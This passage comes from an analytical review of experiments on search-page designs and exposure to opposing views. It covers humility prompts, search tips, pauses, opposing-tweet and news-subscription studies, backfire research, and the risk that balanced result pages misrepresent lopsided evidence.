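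The drop in accuracy on good advice also suggests that a pause might make Marta more doubtful of everything she reads, which would leave her evaluation gap as wide as before. The result would carry over only if the pause made her more critical specifically of the articles she agrees with.

### Prompts for intellectual humility

Alisa Rieger, who led the warning-label experiments, has also tested a way of making people reflect before they search. In *Searching for the Whole Truth*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2023) argue for "boosts" over nudges. Boosts teach people a skill or strengthen one they have. The researchers chose intellectual humility, the awareness that one may be wrong or know too little.

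One of their reasons is that bias can start with the search query, before there are any results to label or cover. In January 2023, most results on Google's page for "should I go vegan?" supported veganism, while all those for "is veganism dangerous?" opposed it. Someone who doubts their own opinion might type a more open question or try both searches.

Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024), in *From Potential to Practice*, then tested three prompts: a short text about intellectual humility and its benefits, a questionnaire about the person's own humility, and a combination of the two. In a preliminary study, 240 people with strong views on a topic rated their humility about it before and after a prompt. In the main study, 299 people saw a prompt or none and then searched on a topic such as homework or bottled water. A comparison group in each study filled in an unrelated questionnaire about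 technology.

| Before the search | Change in self-rated humility (seven-point scale) | Share of clicks on agreeable results | Time on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not tested | 0.33 | 303 seconds |
| Questionnaire about technology | +0.01 | 0.37 | 349 seconds |
| Text about humility | +0.33 | 0.38 | 319 seconds |
| Questionnaire about humility | +0.20 | 0.32 | 249 seconds |
| Text and questionnaire | +0.37 | 0.38 | 280 seconds |

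The prompts raised self-rated humility but had no detectable effect on which results people opened (p = 0.81), how many they opened or how long they spent. When the groups are combined, the selection score is about 0.36 with a prompt and 0.35 without one. The standard error of that difference is roughly 0.04, so a true reduction of more than about 0.07 is unlikely.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that the familiar look of the search page made people fall back on habit, and that their strong opinions got in the way. A simpler explanation is that there was no bias to remove. The page listed ten results that alternated between supporting, opposing and neutral, so three or four agreed with the reader. Someone clicking at random would score between 0.3 and 0.4, and all five groups scored in that range. The researchers acknowledge that this arrangement may have kept bias low.

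A better query also couldn't produce better results in the experiment. The results came from a prepared set in a fixed pattern of viewpoints, so someone who typed a more open query because of the prompt would have seen the same mix as everyone else.

The rise in humility is open to doubt. People who have just read about the benefits of humility know which answer looks good when a questionnaire asks whether their views might be wrong, and *Searching for the Whole Truth* mentions this weakness. When participants in the main study explained their clicks, those who had seen a prompt were less likely to give humble reasons, such as wanting to see both sides, than those who had not.

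The 100 people who did give such reasons searched more thoroughly than the 57 who said they followed the ranking. On average, the lowest result they opened was in position 9.5 and they spent 348 seconds on the task, compared with position 4.7 and 268 seconds for the other group. But both groups had about the same share of agreeable clicks (0.30 and 0.33).

*Boosting Intellectual Humility to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search* (Bredius, 2023) reports the same pattern, with higher humility in one study and no significant change in search behaviour in the next. This master's thesis, which Rieger helped to supervise, appears to describe the same research, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

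The humility prompts were closer to education than to forcing, as Buçinca and colleagues define it, because they came before the search and not at the moment of choosing. The researchers who tested the prompts recommend building them into the search itself. They had planned to test whether any effect would last into later searches, which is supposed to be the advantage of a boost, but dropped this when the first search showed no effect.

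### Teaching people to look at both sides

*Balancing Act* (Bink and Elsweiler, 2024) tested boosts that give people brief tips for searching on controversial topics. *From Tool to Teacher* (Elsweiler, 2026) describes the outcome as more balanced exploration and reports weaker effects for humility prompts and prompts to reflect on a query. *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) says the tips improved behaviour on the results page but did not increase engagement. Both descriptions would be accurate if people opened about as many results as before but divided them more evenly between the two sides.

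That would improve selection, though it is less than the two researchers seem to have wanted. *Boosting Debated Topics*, a project outline that names them both, says that a successful boost should get people to open more results and so learn more about the topic. The outline also lists the experiment with warning labels and covers as a success for boosting, although Rieger's later paper on those designs calls them nudges. If researchers can't agree on whether a design is a boost or a nudge, the distinction matters less than it seems to.

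Tips can increase engagement when they appear at the right time. Bink and colleagues gave 170 people a medical question, such as whether probiotics help with eczema. Some saw an ordinary results page, and others also saw a sidebar with up to four tips. One tip appeared only if a person had opened nothing for 20 seconds. Another, shown when people returned from their first article, advised them to compare sources and mentioned confirmation bias. The sidebar was a prompt that people could ignore, so it didn't force them to act.

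People with the sidebar opened twice as many results (an average of 2.64, compared with 1.30) and typed more queries (1.96, compared with 1.12), but their answers were no more accurate (73.0 percent correct, compared with 73.2). They did slightly better on the harder questions and slightly worse on the easiest ones, perhaps because the tips led some people to doubt an answer that was already right. Similarly, people in the meal experiment did better where they would otherwise have been wrong, but apparently did worse where they would have been right.

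Teaching people to check the news has not worked much better. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Ateia and colleagues, 2025) found no significant benefit from search tips and suggested humility prompts as more promising, although the trial by Rieger and colleagues had already found no effect on searching. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two strategies with 2,666 German adults, one for judging news outlets and one for checking claims. Both produced small improvements in telling reliable from unreliable information, some too small to distinguish from zero.

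### One search page in three versions

Suppose Marta searches for information on school uniforms and gets 12 results, six in favor and six against. One is titled "Five reasons uniforms work".

On an ordinary page, she clicks on it and it opens. The page asks nothing of her, so there is nothing to evade.

In a second version, Marta can see the titles, but the links don't work for the first 30 seconds. She might use the time to read all 12 titles and notice an opposing one that interests her. She might equally choose her article in the first two seconds and look at her phone for the rest. In the meal experiment, people who waited had a question to work on, but Marta already has an opinion about uniforms and may see nothing to work out.

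The timing of the pause matters too. If the page made her wait before every article, four articles would take two extra minutes, and she might save time by dropping the ones she least wanted to read, probably the opposing ones. The pause could therefore increase her selection bias. Delaying only the agreeable articles would avoid this, but the pause would work like a cover, by making one side less convenient to read.

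In a third version, the links work only after Marta types the best reason she can think of against uniforms. This is a written form of considering the opposite, and the only version that directs her thinking towards the other side. If she writes that uniforms are expensive for families with several children, she has a specific claim to look up.

She can evade this too, by typing nonsense, copying the title of an opposing article, or giving a weak reason such as "some children don't like grey". A minimum length would rule out a single letter but not a sentence of nonsense, and hiding the titles until she has written something would prevent copying. Weak reasons are harder to deal with, because software can't easily tell whether she is avoiding the task or doesn't know a better argument. If she tries and can't think of anything, she may conclude that the case against uniforms is weak and start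 her search more confident than before.

A fair test of the third version would need a comparison group that writes the best reason for its own view. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the delay or the effort of writing rather than from thinking about the other side. Researchers would also have to count everyone who gives up at the text box, since the people who stay probably enjoy this kind of exercise.

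## Does seeing the other side improve judgment?

Stance labels, covers, opinion maps and text boxes work in different ways, but the case for all of them rests on the same four premises:

1. People see too little material that opposes their views.
2. The interface makes them see more of it.
3. Seeing more of it makes them evaluate it more fairly.
4. Fairer evaluation brings them closer to the truth.

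An interface improves judgment by this route only if all four are true.

The experiments in the earlier sections mostly support the first two. Readers of ordinary results pages lean towards their own side, though often only slightly, and several designs led people to open more opposing items. But what counts as "too little" depends on the balance of evidence. If Marta, the supporter of school uniforms, reads one opposing article in four, that may be too little when the evidence is evenly divided, and more than enough when nearly all the good evidence favours uniforms. Counting clicks can't show which case applies.

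### Different clicks, same ratings

Few interface studies ask people to rate what they have read. Wang and Liu did, so their experiment can test whether a change in people's reading also changes how they judge what they read. In each search, participants had to open at least three results and rate the usefulness and credibility of each on a four-point scale.

Several of the pages listed five agreeable and five opposing results. When agreeable results took the top three places, 65 percent of clicks in the first search went to agreeable results. When the researchers covered four of the agreeable results, 21 percent did. Yet average ratings hardly differed between pages, at about 3.0 for credibility and 2.9 for usefulness.

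This leaves open whether balanced reading makes people fairer, because these readers showed almost no evaluation bias to begin with. On the most balanced page, they rated agreeable results only about 1 percent higher than everything they had opened. They also averaged only 11 to 15 seconds on each result, which is hardly enough time to find an argument's weak points.

Where researchers found evaluation bias, reading both sides often did not remove it. It persisted in the 1979 death-penalty experiment and among the knowledgeable or competitive readers in Schwind and Buder's studies.

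### A month of opposing tweets

Some researchers worry that opposing material could make people more one-sided. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this with American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In late 2017, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from opposing politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups. Participants didn't know in advance what it would post.

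Participants gave their opinions on ten policy statements before and after, and the researchers combined these into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who did not (p = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper also gives larger estimates for Republicans who complied with the experiment. The effect was 0.19 points for those who followed the account all month and 0.60 for those who answered every question about its tweets correctly. The rise to 0.60 is not separate evidence that closer attention hardens views, because the method assumes that the account affected only people who complied. A stricter definition of compliance therefore divides the same overall difference among fewer people. About 57 percent of the Republicans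 followed the account, and dividing the overall difference of 0.12 by 0.57 gives 0.21, close to the published 0.19. Only 53 people met the strictest definition.

Bail and colleagues don't know why Republicans' opinions shifted. The account may just have exposed them to more politics, or they may have reacted against political elites, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters. Some people may have judged good arguments harshly, but others may have judged bad ones correctly, since a politician's tweet is seldom the best case for a policy. The main outcome doesn't distinguish between these because it measured policy opinions, not ratings of the messages.

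### How rare backfire is

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backfire (a move away from a view after seeing evidence for it) in three survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. They found none, even in conditions where theory suggests it should occur. In all three experiments, the effects were in the direction the information supported. The paper's *Errata* correct eight details but do not change this conclusion.

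Research on false beliefs has come to a similar conclusion. According to *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and later research and media coverage overgeneralized early reports of backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to replicate a 2017 experiment in which corrections of vaccine myths had seemed to backfire. The new study measured each outcome with several questions instead of one, because single questions are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to apparent backfire.

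These results don't directly contradict those of Bail and colleagues, who studied a month of partisan tweets rather than a correction or a single piece of evidence. *Confronting Core Issues* suggests one way to reconcile them. In that study, people read arguments against their own most deeply held political positions, written for each person by the language model GPT-3. Their attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, as political tweets often are.

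The tone of opposing material may therefore matter as much as its quantity. A page that recommends a calm article against uniforms probably won't make Marta more extreme. That alone wouldn't show that her judgment had improved, because she could read the article, dismiss it unfairly and keep the same view.

### Warmer feelings, unchanged opinions

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a much larger experiment on Facebook without paying people to follow anything. In early 2018, 37,494 American adults completed an opening survey. At the end, some were offered subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC, and others were offered up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group received no offer. About half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, and 17,635 participants answered a second survey about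 two months later.

The offers also changed what people read outside Facebook. Over the next two weeks, the news sites visited by the two groups with offers differed in political slant by 14 percent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. This is good evidence that a simple design can broaden people's reading in everyday life. However, Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from accepted outlets that opposed their views, so a platform's ranking can undo part of a design's effect.

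People offered subscriptions to opposing outlets also became slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered subscriptions to agreeable ones. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 for people who subscribed because of the offer. Levy also asked participants how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those who subscribed because of the offer, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about one point. This effect is small, but subscribing took only a few clicks. For comparison, American surveys show that the gap grew by between 4 and 11 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on who is included.

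The slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on political opinions, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Levy's final survey had about 14 times as many participants as the analysis by Bail and colleagues, so a hardening of opinions should have shown up if news from the other side commonly caused it. The experiments also used different material, since news outlets publish reporting as well as partisan messages.

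Feeling less hostile toward the other side could help people judge its arguments more fairly, but Levy didn't test this. A conservative may come to dislike liberals a little less and still find their arguments weak.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, studied a much larger change in what people watched. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox News viewers, who watched an average of 14 hours a week, and assigned more than 300 of them to a treatment group that switched to CNN.

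These viewers became more negative about Donald Trump and more supportive of voting by mail. They were also less likely to agree that Fox News would discuss negative actions by Trump. This last result comes closest to fairer evaluation, because the viewers were judging a source they had relied on. But someone can lose trust in Fox without weighing CNN's arguments any better. CJR adds that the viewers did not change their party identification or their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

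### Attitudes that did not follow the clicks

Search experiments give further reason to doubt that people change their minds because they open more opposing articles. In the second warning-label experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people who opened no results weakened their attitudes about as much as people who opened some (1.01 points against 0.84). People chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the researchers found no difference in their initial attitude strength or thinking style.

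Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, varied the order of search results instead of labelling them. They asked 255 people to prepare for a mock debate on either whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. The page showed six results that agreed with the participant's view first, showed six opposing results first, or alternated between the two sides.

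| Order of results | Share of clicks on agreeable results | Switched to the opposing side | Did not change their attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable first | 0.72 | 12% | 64% |
| Alternating | 0.60 | 6% | 65% |
| Opposing first | 0.28 | 4% | 62% |

The order of the results had a large effect on clicks but no clear effect on attitudes. A slightly smaller share of people switched sides when opposing results came first, but only a handful switched in each condition.

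Attitude change depended much more on how strong people's initial views were. Those who started with weak attitudes moved by 0.79 points on average, those with moderate attitudes by 0.65, and those with the strongest attitudes by 0.08. People who opened a larger share of results that agreed with their views were less likely to have those views weaken (a correlation of 0.30). Rieger, Kulane and colleagues infer that people's selective reading influences their attitudes more than the results a search engine shows them.

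Their own figures give a reason to doubt this. If clicks caused the attitude change, the order of results should have affected attitudes too, because it strongly affected clicks (the correlation between order and agreeable clicks was 0.49). An effect that worked through clicks should produce a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.15 between order and attitude change, but the actual correlation was −0.06. A simpler explanation is that people who are set in their views both open agreeable articles and keep their opinions. The study was exploratory, so a larger experiment should test this before anyone relies on it.

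### Broadening the search itself

These experiments gave people a fixed set of results, but a real search engine's results depend on what people type. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people wrote search terms for six topics. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned one way, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

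Leung and Urminsky assigned such terms at random to test whether they affect beliefs. People who searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" came to view it much more favourably than people who searched for "Nuclear energy is bad" (d = 1.39). The effect was smaller on other topics, such as future crime rates (d = 0.29). In a check with searches about caffeine, people who saw identical results under different search terms ended up with the same beliefs, so the difference came from the results rather than the wording of the query.

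The researchers then tried several remedies, mostly with searches about caffeine and health:

| Remedy | Outcome on a seven-point scale of beliefs |
|---|---|
| Searching a second time | Earlier beliefs predicted later ones at least as strongly |
| Considering in advance how the opposite search term might have changed one's beliefs | The gap between people who searched for benefits and people who searched for risks fell from 1.67 to 0.87 |
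| Searching for "caffeine health benefits and risks" | A one-point difference in earlier beliefs predicted a 0.55-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.64 for people who used their own terms |
| Mixing broader results into the list | The average belief was 4.72, compared with 4.22 for people who saw only results for their own terms |

The prompt to imagine the opposite search, which resembles the "consider the opposite" technique, removed about half of the gap. Broadening the search results required no effort from readers, who found the broader lists as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones.

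Leung and Urminsky say that broader searches promote "belief updating", but people can update towards a wrong answer. The last result in the table shows only that people who saw broader results thought caffeine was healthier, not that their view was more accurate. The broad search term is a better test, because the researchers measured beliefs before and after. Using it slightly reduced the influence of people's earlier beliefs, but that influence remained strong.

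Labels and covers, by contrast, changed clicks but had no detectable effect on attitudes. This doesn't show that broadening the search works better, because the studies differed in other ways. A one-sided search term can fill a page with results for one side, whereas the covers on agreeable results replaced less than one article per reader. Leung and Urminsky also chose caffeine partly because beliefs about it are easy to change, and they expect smaller benefits on polarised topics. Rieger and colleagues recruited only people with firm opinions. A fair comparison would test a broader query and a warning label on the same topic, with the same kind of participants.

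### When half and half misleads

There is little direct evidence on whether fairer reading brings people closer to the truth. Rieger, Kulane and colleagues tested participants on 15 true-or-false statements before and after searching. Neither the order of results nor the share of agreeable clicks was clearly related to how much people learned (correlations of 0.02 and 0.12). The test may have missed some learning because the statements came from Wikipedia, not the articles. In the experiment with search tips on medical questions, people opened twice as many results, but their answers were no more accurate.

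Balance is also open to an objection in principle, because a balanced display can misrepresent the evidence. Suppose researchers have run 100 equally good, independent studies of whether a supplement relieves headaches, and 90 found that it does. A search page designed for balance shows five studies that found relief and five that didn't.

To see what this does to a careful reader, suppose that each study has a 90 percent chance of reaching the right answer. Each favourable study then multiplies the odds that the supplement works by nine, and each unfavourable one divides them by nine. Someone who starts undecided and treats the studies she reads as a random sample will end up with these beliefs:

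| Studies read (favourable / unfavourable) | Belief that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| 9 / 1, a typical random sample of the evidence | over 99.99% |
| 5 / 5, the whole balanced page | 50% |
| 3 / 1, chosen from the balanced page | 99% |
| 1 / 3, chosen from the balanced page | 1% |

A reader who correctly weighs every study on the balanced page learns nothing, even though the evidence is overwhelming, because the page misrepresents how many studies there are on each side. A reader who prefers favourable studies gets closer to the truth, but only because her preference happens to match it. One with the opposite preference becomes almost certain of something false.

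If the page included a note that five studies were picked from each side, the reader would know not to treat the even split as evidence, but she would still need the totals. A sentence at the top stating that 90 of 100 studies found a benefit would help more than any arrangement of the ten results.

Broader searches can cause the same problem. Leung and Urminsky give the example of searches about where Barack Obama was born. A broader list of results might show more false claims to someone whose search would have returned accurate pages, and fewer to someone whose search would have returned mostly false claims. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says the team still needs to find out when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

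### Weighting evidence, or keeping to questions of value

One reply is to weight the page by the quality of the evidence. The headache page would then show nine favourable studies and one unfavourable, and the neutral selection score for a believer would be 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Weighting studies by quality requires more than counting them. If 81 of the 90 favourable studies analysed the same set of patients, they should count roughly as one. There would then be ten independent favourable results and ten unfavourable ones, so the balanced page would have been right. Someone has to check for such overlap, and on contested topics people will disagree about who should. As with hidden results, whoever sets the weights also gains power over what others read. A mistaken expert consensus would fill most of the page, so designers should at least keep the strongest dissenting study easy to find.

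Another reply is to use balanced pages only for questions of value. Rieger, Kulane and colleagues make a similar distinction between debated topics. Scientific evidence strongly supports the claim that human activities are the main cause of climate change, but there are reasonable arguments on both sides of whether to legalise recreational drugs. Giving both sides equal space suits the drug debate much better than the climate one.

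Many questions, however, involve both values and facts. Whether to legalise drugs depends partly on how much people value personal freedom and partly on what would happen to addiction rates. A page could give equal space to the arguments about freedom while showing the research on addiction in proportion to its strength. The warning-label experiments did not make this distinction. They used the same even split for school uniforms and for whether milk is healthy, which is largely a factual question.

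Restricting balance to questions of value also makes its benefits harder to test. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers, and even if they do, researchers have no agreed answers to score participants against. Measuring attitude change instead doesn't solve the problem because, as Rieger and colleagues point out, people with well-rounded knowledge have less reason to change their minds. It is therefore unclear which direction of change, if any, would indicate responsible opinion formation.

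A more practical test is whether people can explain the best case for the side they reject. Marta might read the arguments against uniforms and learn that the cost is a serious problem for large families. She might still support uniforms because she cares more about equality between pupils, but she would understand the trade-off better.
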